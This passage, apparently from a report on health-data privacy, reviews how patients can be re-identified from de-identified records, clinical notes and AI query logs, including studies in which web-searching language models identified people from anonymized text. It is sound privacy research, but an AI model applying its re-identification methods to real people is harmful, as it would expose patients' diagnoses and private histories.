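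There are two reasons to treat the original rates with caution. First, Yoo and colleagues contacted no patients and assumed that their matches were as reliable as Washington's, but even a unique match can be wrong. In Maine, exactly one record had the right age, sex, town, hospital and quarter for each of 47 people, but only 26 of those records also matched on injuries and other details. Some people in the news had probably never been admitted, so the record belonged to someone else. Second, the counts for Maine do not add up, since the two stages of matching produced 26 and 35 matches, a total of 61 instead of 69.

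The percentages in the table apply to people whom a newspaper had already named. The eight matches that remained after redaction are about 0.008 percent of all 105,808 hospital stays in the Maine file, close to the 0.013 percent in the government's test of Safe Harbor data. The average rate can therefore be low even when the rate is much higher for the few patients whose cases were in the news.

### The Australian billing records

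In August 2016, Australia's health department published up to 30 years of billing records for medical services and prescriptions, covering a random 10 percent of the population, or about 2.9 million people. The department gave only each patient's year of birth, grouped the states into four broad regions, shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks and removed the rarest services. Users downloaded the data about 1,500 times in a month. The department withdrew the data after three researchers at the University of Melbourne showed that they could decrypt doctors' ID numbers.

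In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) then tried to identify patients without decrypting anything. Teague first searched for herself. The data contained 17,310 women born in her year. Adding the years in which she had two of her children left 59, and adding her state left 23. None matched her children's exact birth dates, even allowing for the shifted dates, so she was not in the sample. But the search showed that if she had been, a few facts of the kind found in a short biography would have isolated her.

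Culnane and colleagues next wrote 43 queries from news stories and other public information about politicians, athletes and others. Seven queries returned exactly one record. Three of these relied on the dates of several births, and the other four each relied on a single operation. The data covered a 10 percent sample, so only about four of the 43 people should have been in it, and some of the seven matches were probably coincidences. The researchers estimated that three or four were correct.

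The researchers did not confirm the matches with patients, but they checked some of them against national statistics on how often doctors billed for each service by month, state and age range. One newspaper had described a patient as the oldest person in the state to have a certain operation. The statistics listed two such operations in the right month and age range, one simple and one complex, and the sample contained the complex one. The match was certain if the oldest patient had the complex version. Without knowing which version the patient had, the chance of a wrong match was 50 percent. For the other three operations, that chance could have been as high as 67, 80 and 90 percent.

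A rare medical event can still point to the wrong person. A senator's tuberculosis in early 1996 was public knowledge, and the sample contained one man of the right age who had been tested for the disease at the right time. Because such tests were uncommon, the researchers were fairly confident they had found him. National statistics then showed four tests in his state and age range during that period, instead of the usual one or none, and the match proved false. Tuberculosis spreads between people who know each other, so its cases cluster. An inherited disease weakens the calculation for Query B in the same way.

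Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2018), concluded that doctors in the data were reasonably identifiable but patients were not. It called the risk to patients "extremely low" because an intruder would need to know unusual facts or a very full medical history, and would then struggle to confirm a match in a 10 percent sample. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the Melbourne team objected that it had confidently re-identified several patients.

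The regulator and the researchers were partly measuring different things. The regulator's conclusion is plausible for a patient chosen at random, but for someone whose operation was in the newspaper, the risk depends mostly on whether that person is in the data. The researchers found 4,919 records in the sample that matched a service billed only once nationally for that month, state and age range. Anyone who knew that one of those patients had received the service could identify the record with certainty.

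The department's deletion of rare events also gave people limited protection. More than 55,000 women in the sample still had a unique combination of birth year and children's birth dates, even after allowing for the shifted dates. Culnane and colleagues argue that removing unusual people cannot solve the problem, since everyone is unusual once enough is known about them. Deleting the rare detail is not possible in Query B, because the question is about the rare disease itself.

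### Automated searches for a name

These studies required researchers to read news stories and write matching rules. AI models that can search the web now do similar work from a block of text. Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *AgentDoxx* on 822 invented interviews about work, each based on a real person who had gone public on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, told the models to identify the speaker, and blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people.

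The best five setups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of interviews. For six setups, Wen and Li found that 89 to 97 percent of the names given with high confidence were correct. Filtering by confidence removes some of the protection that false matches offered in Maine, where a person had to check each candidate.

The results do not show how often patients could be identified. Wen and Li chose people with public web pages and used interviews about their jobs, which contain more searchable facts than a one-line clinical question. The woman in Query B resembles these subjects if she has a fundraising page that names her disease and town, but a web search will not find her diagnosis if nobody has posted it online.

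### When a diagnosis counts as an identifier

Safe Harbor's catch-all for unique characteristics and its actual knowledge condition could both cover a rare diagnosis. Under the catch-all, HHS defines an identifying characteristic as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows for identification, and gives the example of a university president, whom anyone can look up. A disease shared by 680 Americans does not distinguish one person in the same way. A disease with one known patient would, but that patient's name may not be public.

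HHS's closest clinical example falls under actual knowledge instead. If a patient gives birth to an unusually large number of babies at once, the news media report it, and the hospital knows about the coverage, the hospital cannot treat that record as de-identified, even after removing every listed item. All three facts matter because HHS defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient.

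A hospital does not have actual knowledge that its data could identify patients merely because it has read studies like Sweeney's. HHS reasons that Safe Harbor is meant to be simple, and that a hospital doesn't have to assume every recipient has a researcher's skills. A hospital does have actual knowledge if someone tells it that a particular recipient has a means of identifying patients.

Query B, which can otherwise pass unchanged, fails the actual-knowledge condition if the doctor's hospital knows that the local paper ran a story about the patient and her disease, and that a reader could connect the story to the query. Doctors who treat a rare disease often know their patients well enough to have heard about a fundraiser, so the condition is more useful here than for most patients, but the doctor still has to think of it before typing the question.

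### First cases, small towns and relatives

Suppose a doctor asks an AI model about a combination of symptoms that nobody has reported before. The anonymity set is one person worldwide, so there is no need to narrow it by region or age. On the day of the query, perhaps only the patient's family and care team could recognize the case. The risk rises if the doctor later publishes a case report or the patient speaks to a journalist, even though the stored query has not changed. Culnane and colleagues make the same point about published data, which someone might examine decades later with information that does not exist today.

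In a small town, even common conditions can single people out. If Query A's 350 men are spread evenly over a population of 2 million, a town of 5,000 would have fewer than one on average, and a patient there would have about a 42 percent chance of being the only match. Safe Harbor removes the town's name, but HHS does not require removing the doctor's name, which can reveal the town.

*Social Media and Health Care (Part II)* describes a 2011 case in which an emergency physician discussed a patient on Facebook without naming the person. She included enough detail for others in her community to identify the patient easily from local knowledge, and she lost her job.

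Ahmed, Jagsi and colleagues (2020), in *Public Disclosure on Social Media of Identifiable Patient Information by Health Professionals*, studied stories that doctors, nurses and other health workers posted on Twitter in May 2018 under the hashtag #ShareAStoryInOneTweet. Of 754 posts about other people, 15 included a patient's name, but the researchers judged that friends or family could probably recognize the situation in 242 (32 percent). They also judged that patients could probably recognize themselves in 162 of the 348 posts about patients who might still be alive.

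The researchers made these judgments without asking any families. One of them rated every post and a second rated a tenth of them, with 87 percent agreement. People also choose striking stories for social media, so the rate for routine clinical questions is probably lower. Still, 2 percent of posts had names and 32 percent seemed recognizable, a gap large enough to show that deleting names does little to stop people close to a patient from recognizing the patient.

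Such recognition may not always be harmful. A brother who recognizes his sister in Query B learns as little as the daughter who recognizes her father in Query A. HHS still treats recognition by a relative as identification. In another of its examples, a hospital knows that a researcher on its staff has a family member in a data set and would be able to recognize that person from a series of operations. The data fail Safe Harbor whether or not the researcher learns anything new.

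There are good reasons for that strict approach. A relative may know about the disease but not about the depression or past drug use listed further down a pasted case. One record that Yoo and colleagues matched to a young crash victim included a history of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. A patient may also feel betrayed to find the case outside the clinic, even if no stranger recognizes it. The loss of privacy is much smaller when a short question contains only what the family knows.

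### The case for sharing rare-disease data

Rare diseases also offer the strongest reasons to share data. Query B's condition affects about four patients in a region of 2 million, so no single hospital there could learn much about it from its own records. The 2026 paper *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* summarizes the general benefits of sharing: researchers can check published findings, run new analyses and combine data sets. Combining data sets matters most when each contains only a few patients.

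Recent rare-disease projects have mostly responded to the risk of re-identification by controlling who gets the data. *Safety and feasibility of oral zinc for patients with GNAO1-related disorders (ZINCGNAO1)*, a 2026 report on a German trial in children and young adults with an ultra-rare disorder, does not make its patient data public because someone might re-identify participants even after de-identification. Researchers can apply for the data between two and five years after publication, but an independent committee must approve their plans and they must sign an agreement. *Mapping Rare Disease Registries in Brazil*, also from 2026, recommends a unified national registry but warns that low prevalence, genetic variants, location and family history make such data hard to anonymize fully. It proposes treating individual records as sensitive personal data rather than as anonymous data.

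Evidence from larger research programs suggests that careful handling can keep the risk low. *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a 2025 review, judges the risk of re-identification in properly maintained genetic databases "not significant" at present, though "non-trivial." One program it covers, All of Us, holds data on 329,084 Americans. To guard against the kind of matching that worked in Washington, it makes locations less specific, randomizes collection dates and suppresses public events that someone could trace to a participant. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* cites modeling by Xia and colleagues in which the estimated risk fell significantly once they accounted for what attackers could realistically do and whether people had disclosed that they were in the data.

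Unlike a research data set, a query to an AI model may improve the patient's own treatment. The doctor in Query B may never have seen the condition before, so advice drawn from the published literature could help that patient more than the man in Query A. The doctor can keep this benefit while revealing less about her. If her age matters only because she could become pregnant, the doctor could write "woman of childbearing age", which would give the model the same relevant information and raise the number of Americans who fit the description from about 24 to about 150.

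## What free-text notes reveal after identifiers are removed

Queries A and B contain no names, dates or places, so a program that removes identifiers would return both unchanged. A clinical note gives such a program much more to do. Suppose the doctor in Query A pastes in the patient's note instead of summarizing the case. This one is invented:

*Mr. Keller, 58, of Millport, seen 3 March. Type 2 diabetes, stage 3 kidney disease. His wife Ruth says he has often forgotten his tablets since he retired as captain of the island ferry.*

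Under Safe Harbor, the doctor would have to remove Keller, Millport, 3 March and Ruth. A program that does this can miss an identifier, perhaps Ruth, whose name appears in the middle of a sentence. It can also remove all four and still leave the patient recognizable, because Safe Harbor does not list occupations and few people have been captain of an island ferry.

Better software can remove a missed name, but it would have to go beyond the listed identifiers to remove the mention of the ferry, which the rule allows to stay. Some studies report both failures as a single rate, which makes it hard to tell how much improving the software would help.

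### How programs find identifiers

Developers have built three kinds of program for this job:

- Rule-based programs search for patterns, such as digits arranged like a phone number, and compare words with dictionaries of names, towns and hospitals. They would easily catch "3 March", and would catch "Ruth" if the dictionary included it.
- Trained models learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. They use context, so they can recognize "Keller" after "Mr." even if they have never seen the name.
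- Large language models follow written instructions. In the toolkit that Burkin (2026) describes in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, a model running on a local computer reads the note and lists the identifiers it finds. An ordinary program then looks for each item in the text and ignores any that the model made up.

Many tools combine these methods and remove everything that any of them flags.

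Researchers score the results by recall, the share of the real identifiers that the program found, and precision, the share of its removals that were identifiers. If a program removed Keller, Millport and 3 March from the note above, along with the harmless words "tablets" and "island", its recall would be 75 percent (three of four identifiers) and its precision 60 percent (three of five removals).

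Recall matters more than precision for privacy. A missed name can expose a patient, and nobody can take it back once the text has been shared, whereas a wrongly deleted word only makes the note less useful. For this reason, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) uses recall as its main measure of safety. But recall means little by itself. *Morpheus* (2026), a test of a program for Greek clinical notes, points out that a program that deletes the whole document has 100 percent recall.

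Precision matters more in a query than in a research archive, because the AI model's answer depends on the clinical facts. If a program deleted "stage 3 kidney disease" from the note, the model might suggest an unsuitable drug. The Greek program altered 2.8 percent of the clinical details that the test required it to keep.

### How often programs miss identifiers

*Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) compared six programs on six collections of clinical text. Burkin cites one failure from this comparison, in which a trained model found 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based programs found 97 percent.

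The gap partly reflects the notes used to develop each program. Developers built the dictionary programs on notes from the same Boston hospital that supplied the nursing notes. The trained model learned from a different collection, in which most names appear at the top of the document near the record number. Nurses mention names anywhere in a note, which is probably why the model missed so many.

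The programs ranked differently on other collections. On one with deliberately unrealistic names, such as "Linemase D. Jesc", the trained model found 63 percent of names and the two dictionary programs found 47 and 39 percent. On radiology reports from a Toronto children's hospital, no program found more than 57 percent, and the trained model found only 14 percent. All of the programs did worse than their developers had reported.

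Moore and colleagues then combined the trained model with one of the dictionary programs. The combination found between 88 and 99 percent of all identifiers in every collection. On the nursing notes, however, the published scores imply that only about 18 percent of the words it removed were identifiers.

Burkin ran another comparison in 2026, using half of the same nursing notes, discharge summaries from the same hospital, and 1,051 clinical search queries written by an AI model. The hospital texts contained realistic substitutes for the patients' identifiers. An identifier counted as found if a program flagged any part of it. The table shows recall, then precision, in percent.

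| Program | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Synthetic queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and dictionaries) | 97 / 73 | 92 / 96 | 86 / 95 |
| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | 91 / 7 | 99 / 72 | 97 / 94 |
| Stanford/Penn (trained model) | 96 / 64 | 74 / 98 | 99.7 / 98 |
| Burkin's language model with rules | 97 / 83 | 94 / 99 | 99.6 / 99.6 |
| The same plus a trained model | 99 / 54 | 95 / 96 | 99.7 / 97 |

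No program did best on everything. Philter found the most identifiers in the discharge summaries, but on the nursing notes more than nine in ten of its removals were mistakes. The Stanford/Penn model's recall fell from 96 percent on the nursing notes to 74 percent on the discharge summaries, almost entirely because it missed names that Burkin had generated to fill blanks in the original text. Burkin acknowledges that generated names may differ from real ones.

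Burkin also had an advantage, because he developed his toolkit on the other half of the same two collections. The deid program had an even bigger advantage on the nursing notes, because its developers had built some of its lists from them. When Burkin asked the language model to double-check the identifiers it had found, the model wrongly discarded about a quarter of the real ones.

Overall scores can also hide which patients and which details a program protects badly:

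- Names: On the collection it was trained on, the trained model in Moore and colleagues' test scored 92 percent on a measure that combines recall and precision. It found only 72 percent of the names, because most identifiers in clinical notes are dates, which are easier to find.
- Places: Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, tested four large language models on Stanford notes, and none found more than 66 percent of locations. A smaller model that they trained found 79 percent of hospital names in the Stanford notes but 39 percent in an older collection from elsewhere.
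- Names and addresses from other languages: Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained a model on notes with US-style identifiers. It found 99 percent of those, but only 75 to 83 percent when they switched to names, addresses and phone numbers in Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali styles.

Zambare and colleagues largely closed that last gap by training on a mixture of styles, which raised recall above 99 percent. Until developers do the same, patients whose names are unusual in the training data will get weaker protection.

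Even a program with high recall leaves at least one identifier in many notes, because each note contains so many. The 100 cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues studied averaged 53 identifiers each. In Burkin's best result on nursing notes, a program found 98.9 percent of identifiers. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, only about 56 percent of notes with 53 identifiers would have all of them removed. Real mistakes tend to cluster in certain notes, so the true share would probably be higher. Most of the identifiers left behind would also be less revealing than a patient's name.

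### Identifiers that the reference labels missed

Researchers measure a program's recall by having people mark every identifier in a set of notes, then counting how many of the marked items the program finds. If the people miss an identifier, the program's score doesn't drop when it misses the same one, and finding it counts as a false alarm.

Palacios and colleagues found that human annotators had missed identifiers in 100 notes from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers, and language models then flagged 414 possible identifiers they had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all 49 to be real identifiers, including hospital abbreviations such as "TCH", building names and operating room codes.

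The researchers then corrected the answer key for ten notes, adding 227 identifiers. A language model given a standard list of HIPAA identifiers had found 97 percent of the identifiers in the original key for those notes. When the researchers scored the same output against the corrected key, the figure fell to 85 percent.

This drop probably overstates the problem in ordinary notes, because the researchers chose the ten notes where the models and the key disagreed most. The added items also mostly revealed places, and "TCH" is much less identifying than a child's surname. Palacios and colleagues argue that a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a patient, which is true for some children but not for most.

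When the researchers' instructions named the kinds of local identifier that the model kept missing, it found 48 of the 61 it had missed before. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so the gain could be smaller in new ones. Each hospital would also have to write its own version, since a model may not recognize local abbreviations such as "TCH".

### How substitutes hide a missed name

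A program can replace an identifier with a label such as [NAME] or with an invented substitute. Labels make a missed name stand out. If the program changed "Mr. Keller" to "Mr. [NAME]" but missed "Ruth", a reader would know that "Ruth" was a real name.

With substitutes, the note might begin "Mr. Ortiz, 58, of Fairview, seen 19 April" and still mention his wife Ruth. A reader could not easily tell that Ruth was the one real name. Researchers call this technique "hiding in plain sight". It works best when the program misses few names and its invented names resemble the real ones.

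Posada and colleagues prepared 1,381 Stanford notes for release by replacing names with plausible ones and record numbers with others in the same format. They moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, between 3 and 90 days, so that the time between visits stayed correct.

Data with substituted identifiers are pseudonymized if someone holds a key that can restore the originals. Substitution would also leave the ferry in Mr. Ortiz's note exactly as it was in Mr. Keller's.

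### Matching cleaned notes to patients

To find out how much identity survives in a cleaned note, researchers can try to match it to its patient. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) did this in *DIRI*, a study of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York:

1. They cleaned the notes with three programs, namely Philter, a trained model called ClinicalBERT, and another trained model developed for Dutch records.
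2. They trained a matching model on some of the cleaned notes together with patient profiles, which contained details such as birth date, sex, address and record number.
3. They gave the matching model other cleaned notes and counted how often it ranked the right patient first among several thousand.

The model matched about 90 percent of notes before any cleaning. When ClinicalBERT, the most effective of the three, hid 5 percent of the text, the model still matched about 40 percent of notes. With more than 20 percent of the text hidden, the model matched 9 percent. A random guess would have succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time.

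The experiment made matching easier than it would be for an outsider. The researchers had a profile for every patient and chose notes containing many of the details in the profiles. When they had used the first note for each patient instead, the model matched only 5 percent. All of the patients also came from one hospital system, so the model didn't have to search the population of a whole city.

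The 9 percent includes both kinds of failure. Morris and colleagues report that ClinicalBERT hid all the identifiers it detected, but others could have remained in the notes. They examined correct matches among heavily masked notes and attributed about half to quasi-identifiers. In one case, age, sex and city were enough because no other patient in the database shared all three. But Safe Harbor requires removing the city, so this patient was exposed partly because the software had missed it.

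If half of the 9 percent came from quasi-identifiers, then quasi-identifiers accounted for 4 or 5 percent of notes. Cases like this one would lower the share due to text that was allowed to stay. The study is stronger evidence that common programs leave usable clues than that perfect removal would fail.

### Guessing a patient's home district from a diagnosis

Jiang and colleagues at New York University focused on the text that remains after de-identification. They argue that a person's life shapes three kinds of detail in a note: the listed identifiers, the medical facts, and everything else, such as hobbies. De-identification removes the first kind, but the other two are still related to who the person is. In their example, a note says that a patient is pregnant and loves dressage, a form of competitive riding. Even without a birth date or ZIP code, a reader can infer that she is an adult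 woman and probably lives in an affluent area.

They tested the argument on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at the university's hospital system. After cleaning the notes with Philter, they trained a small language model to infer six traits:

- the patient's sex
- the home district, meaning one of New York City's five boroughs or somewhere else
- the year of the note
- the month of the note
- whether income in the patient's ZIP code was above or below the median
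- whether the patient had public or private insurance

The model inferred sex correctly more than 99.7 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because notes contain "he" and "she". It did better than random guessing on all six traits, even when trained on only 1,000 notes.

The home district results are the most informative because the researchers also varied the amount of text. They report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"). For a single district such as Brooklyn, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher Brooklyn score to a random patient who lives there than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing, and 100 percent means the model always ranks the two correctly. The researchers combined the AUCs for all the districts into one weighted average.

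| What the model read | AUC for home district |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Full note | 82.78 |

The de-identified notes kept about 86 percent of the full notes' advantage over guessing (28.35 of 32.78 points). Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that people consider safe to share.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, 82.78 is a low score for a model with access to full notes, since a home address would reveal the district. Perhaps few notes included an address, or the model did not read far enough to reach it. In either case, removing identifiers could not have lowered the score much. Second, Philter misses some identifiers. If it left in the name of a local clinic, the model could have used that to infer the district.

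The diagnosis-only result avoids the second problem because the model received only the diagnosis. It shows that a diagnosis carries some information about where a patient lives, presumably because illnesses are more common in some districts than others. But 58.57 is not far above 50, so for most patients a diagnosis gives only a weak hint about which of a few very large districts they live in.

### From six traits to one patient

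Jiang and colleagues then tried to identify patients. They used the inferred traits to select everyone who fitted from a list of patients, then picked one at random. The chance of success is

(chance that the right patient is in the group) × (1 ÷ size of the group)

If the right patient is in the group 10 percent of the time and the group contains 29 people, the chance of picking the patient is 0.10 ÷ 29, or about 0.34 percent.

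The researchers' best rate was also 0.34 percent, though they didn't necessarily achieve it with those numbers. Always guessing the most common traits achieved at best 0.0091 percent, so the model did about 37 times better. At 0.34 percent, the model would correctly identify about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients tested, compared with one or two by guessing.

The experiment gave the attacker the complete list of patients. To use all six traits, the list also had to include each patient's insurance type and the month and year of the note. A hospital or insurer has such a list, but a voter list does not include insurance types or visit dates.

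The 0.34 percent is also the highest of many results. For each trait, the attacker could accept the model's top guess, its top two guesses, and so on, and the researchers tried all 5,760 combinations. A real attacker would have to choose one without knowing which would work best. The comparison with guessing is fairer than the rate itself, since the researchers reported the best result for guessing too.

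Jiang and colleagues applied the 0.34 percent rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and concluded that accepting it as safe would mean exposing more than 800,000 people. This is the most quoted figure and needs the most caution, because the rate depends on the length of the list. If the list were ten times as long, with the same mix of people, every group would be ten times as large and the rate would fall to 0.034 percent. The figure of 800,000 therefore assumes that an attacker could place each person on a list about as short as the one in the experiment, that everyone's notes are available, and that one New York hospital system represents every US city.

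Jiang and colleagues reply that real attackers could do better than their experiment, which used a small model that picked at random from each group. An attacker could narrow the group down with a much larger model, leaked records, social media and web searches. The researchers describe 0.34 percent as a conservative lower bound.

The *AgentDoxx* experiment showed that a web search can do much better than a random pick at the final step when the person has a public profile. But the 0.34 percent rate relies on a full patient list, so it is not a lower bound for an attacker without one.

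Prior knowledge can make hidden details much easier to recover. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) hid personal details in judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and had a model fill them back in. The model recovered about 15 percent of the details with general background documents, and 57 percent when it could also consult the original judgments. These figures count details rather than people, and court judgments differ from medical notes.

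### A study that found pseudonymized text very safe

*The Text Beside the Image*, a 2026 preprint by Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues in Erlangen, Germany, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. The team combined 13 name-detection programs and put a substitute in place of every name that any of them flagged. In 400 German cardiology letters, this left only one of 2,800 mentions of a person unchanged. In a 2026 blog post with the same title, Maier wrote that with enough detectors, pseudonymizing clinical free text "has become very safe".

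The researchers also tested whether an attacker could identify people despite the substitutes. One attack tried to match common substitutes with common real names, and it identified nobody in four collections of text. Another compared the words around a name in different documents to work out whether they concerned the same person. On the hospital letters, the best version of this attack succeeded 0.71 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among 207 people.

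That second result is weak evidence of how well the protection works, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. The attack worked only 2.73 percent of the time even with the original names in place. More than half of the people appeared in just one letter, so there was no second letter to compare it with, and discharge letters use much the same words about everyone. The team had also started with already de-identified letters and inserted invented names into them.

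The strongest evidence comes from a collection of 58,636 company e-mails. The attack named the right person 72 percent of the time in the original text. Replacement sharply cut that rate, to 0.93 percent, or to 3.94 percent when the researchers trained the attacker on examples. Both rates are still well above the 0.03 percent expected from guessing.

The e-mails also show why the team combined so many programs. When the team replaced a name only if at least two programs agreed, the names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack succeeded about five times as often. Maier concluded that "the leak is the identifier you failed to find", so developers should improve recall before looking for cleverer substitutes.

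In a further test, the researchers gave a language model a passage and ten candidate names. With the original text of court judgments, it almost always chose the correct name. Its accuracy fell to 34 percent when labels replaced the names and to 11 percent when false names replaced them, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The model had probably been trained on these public judgments, and the false names probably interfered with its recall of the real ones. An attacker could undo this protection by replacing the false names with labels. On the hospital letters, which are not freely available online, the model did no better than chance with either labels or false names.

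The protection had limits that matter for clinical use. The 13 combined programs also replaced about 13 percent of the non-identifying words in the letters. The team deliberately left dates unchanged, and 9.5 percent of the letters still contained some kind of identifier.

The Erlangen and New York results are compatible because they measure different failures. Maier and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover names or connect documents about the same person, but not whether someone could recognize a patient from a diagnosis or a life story. Their method would almost certainly replace the names Keller and Ruth, but it is not designed to remove the ferry, and their attacks would not have detected the risk of leaving it in.

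### What carries over to shorter queries

Researchers have run most of these tests on hospital notes, which are longer than most questions to an AI model. A short query contains fewer identifiers for a program to miss. Burkin's synthetic queries had about three each, and at 98.9 percent recall, a program would remove every identifier from about 97 percent of such queries, compared with 56 percent of the long cancer notes. His full toolkit missed only 8 of the 2,976 identifiers in his queries, but an AI model wrote those queries, and a hurried doctor's abbreviations would probably be harder to handle.

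Doctors typing into a phone usually remove identifiers by hand, and none of these studies measured how well they do this. The trained annotators in Houston overlooked their own hospital's abbreviation, so a busy doctor pasting a long note is likely to miss some identifiers too. If a service removes identifiers after the text arrives, the company has already received the original. Removing them on the hospital's own computers, as Burkin's toolkit does, avoids this.

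A short query also contains less information about the patient. Morris and colleagues' model matched 16 percent of patients during training when it was given 128 word fragments of each note, and 90 percent when the limit was raised to 512. They reselected the notes each time, which accounts for some of the increase, but longer text generally gives a model more information. The New York result for diagnosis alone is the closest to a one-line question, and there the model did only slightly better than guessing.

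That average does not apply to Query B. Better identifier removal makes no difference to the patient, because the name of her disease is what narrows the search.

The main risk for a patient like Mr. Keller comes from pasting his note into the query, because the note carries nearly all the risks that these studies found in clinical notes. A doctor who writes the question from scratch can leave out more than any program that follows the list. For a choice of diabetes drug, the useful facts in the invented note are his age, sex, two diseases and forgotten tablets, so the doctor has no reason to mention the ferry.

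## What a query log adds to the text of a query

Query A is fairly safe on its own because about 350 men in a region of 2 million fit it. Storing it can make it less safe, because services also record who sent a query, when and from where, and a reader can use those records to work out details that the doctor left out. The third premise of the case for de-identification, that storing a cleaned query doesn't change how safe it is, would be true if a log held only the query's text.

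### What a service stores beside the words

Practices vary, but a medical chatbot could store any of these with a query:

| Stored item | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Account name and email address | Who the doctor is, or who the patient is if the patient wrote the query |
| Verified medical license | The doctor's full name and specialty |
| Internet address of the connection | The approximate town, or the hospital whose network the doctor used |
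| Time | The likely week or day of the patient's visit |
| Earlier turns in the conversation | More facts about the same case |
| Uploaded files | A whole note, lab report or scan, perhaps with the patient's name in the file name |

A study and a court filing show that companies keep data about queries beyond their text. Feng and colleagues built their public question set from OpenEvidence queries sent between June 7 and 14, 2026. They took 100 questions from US physicians in each of 36 specialties and left out any asked partway through a conversation. This selection required records of when each query arrived, the physician's specialty and whether the query followed earlier messages. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses old ChatGPT conversations for storage but can still search them by creation date without decompressing the text.

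These items can restore the places and dates that Safe Harbor removes. The US government's registry of clinicians is public and lists practice addresses, so anyone who knows a doctor's name can look up the clinic. The time of the query suggests when the patient was there. A doctor who leaves out "Millport" and "3 March" may still reveal both to the company.

The clues can also mislead. A doctor might ask about a patient the evening before an appointment or a month after it, or on behalf of a colleague in another town. Some questions that seem to describe real patients come from doctors studying for exams. A clinic's address is only a rough guide to where its patients live.

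Patients who write about themselves have less protection, because they usually sign in with a personal email address. Even if a patient deletes every direct identifier from the message, the log entry still contains that address.

### Query A with a place and a date

Suppose the log shows that Query A came from a clinic that serves 1 percent of the region. The clinic would then have about 3.5 of the 350 men who fit the query. If such men see their doctor about five times a year, roughly one in ten comes in during any given week. If the doctor typed the question in the week of the visit, the expected number of other men who fit and came in that week is 0.35. The chance that there are none is e^(−0.35), or about 70 percent.

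| What the reader knows besides the text | Expected number of others who fit | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|
| The region | 350 | Almost 0% |
| The clinic | 3.5 | 3% |
| The clinic and the week | 0.35 | 70% |
| The clinic and the day | 0.07 | 93% |

A larger clinic makes it much less likely that only one patient fits the query. A hospital that serves 20 percent of the region would have about 70 such men as patients and see seven of them in a typical week, so the chance that nobody else fits would be only about 0.1 percent. A kidney specialist's clinic would also see many more of these men than a general clinic of the same size.

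A reader of the log still needs a list of the clinic's visits that week, with each patient's age and diagnoses, to identify the man. The clinic and the insurer have such records, but the AI company normally does not. The calculation therefore applies only to someone who has both the log and the visit data, such as a thief who has stolen both, a hospital that runs its own AI service, or a company whose chatbot connects to patients' records.

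Most people who hold the visit data already know that the man has diabetes and kidney disease. They would learn something new only if the conversation included details missing from his record. An insurer, for example, might not know that he often forgets to take his tablets.

The reader needs much less information to single out the patient in Query B. If the log places her doctor in a region of 2 million people, usually nobody else there fits her description, so the date adds little. Her main protection is that patients with rare diseases often travel to specialist centers, so her doctor may work far from where she lives, and the same center may treat several women like her.

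### Many queries from one account

A company can remove names, license numbers and internet addresses from a log before studying or sharing it. If it replaces each account identifier with a code, the log is pseudonymized, and all entries from one account remain linked. A reader can then combine facts from separate queries.

In the best-known example, the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users in August 2006, with each account name replaced by a number. As OpenAI noted in its court filing, two New York Times reporters still identified one user from her searches. She had looked for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. Neither search alone would have identified her, but the number showed that the same person had made both.

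Her searches also included medical symptoms, and she told the reporters that she often looked up illnesses for friends. Anyone who identified her and read the log as her medical history would have attributed her friends' illnesses to her. The AOL case shows that someone can identify a person from a log without names. It doesn't show how often this is possible, because the reporters identified one user out of 650,000 and it is unclear how many others they could have found.

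The same thing can happen within a single conversation. Suppose the doctor in Query A asks two more questions, one mentioning that the man has psoriasis and the other that he has glaucoma. If 1 man in 30 has psoriasis and 1 in 50 has glaucoma, and neither is related to his other illnesses, the expected number of matching men falls from 350 to about 12 and then to 0.23. The chance that nobody else in the region fits would be about 79 percent, even if the reader knew nothing about the clinic or the date. Each question passes Safe Harbor on its own, and so does the whole conversation unless the doctor knows that the details would identify the patient.

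If the doctor asked those questions in separate conversations, a reader would first have to realize that they concerned the same man, which is hard when a busy doctor's account covers many patients. Most health questions in a patient's own account concern one person or one family, and the account may also contain questions about work, travel and money. Accumulated queries are therefore a greater risk for patients who use chatbots themselves than for patients whose doctors use them.

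### Matching a writer's history to a name

The AOL reporters had to read one woman's searches by hand. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI models can do this cheaply for large numbers of people. They started with people whose identities they could check and removed the direct identifiers, so they could count how often a program identified the right person.

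The first test used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each person's comments, removed names and links, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model identified 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

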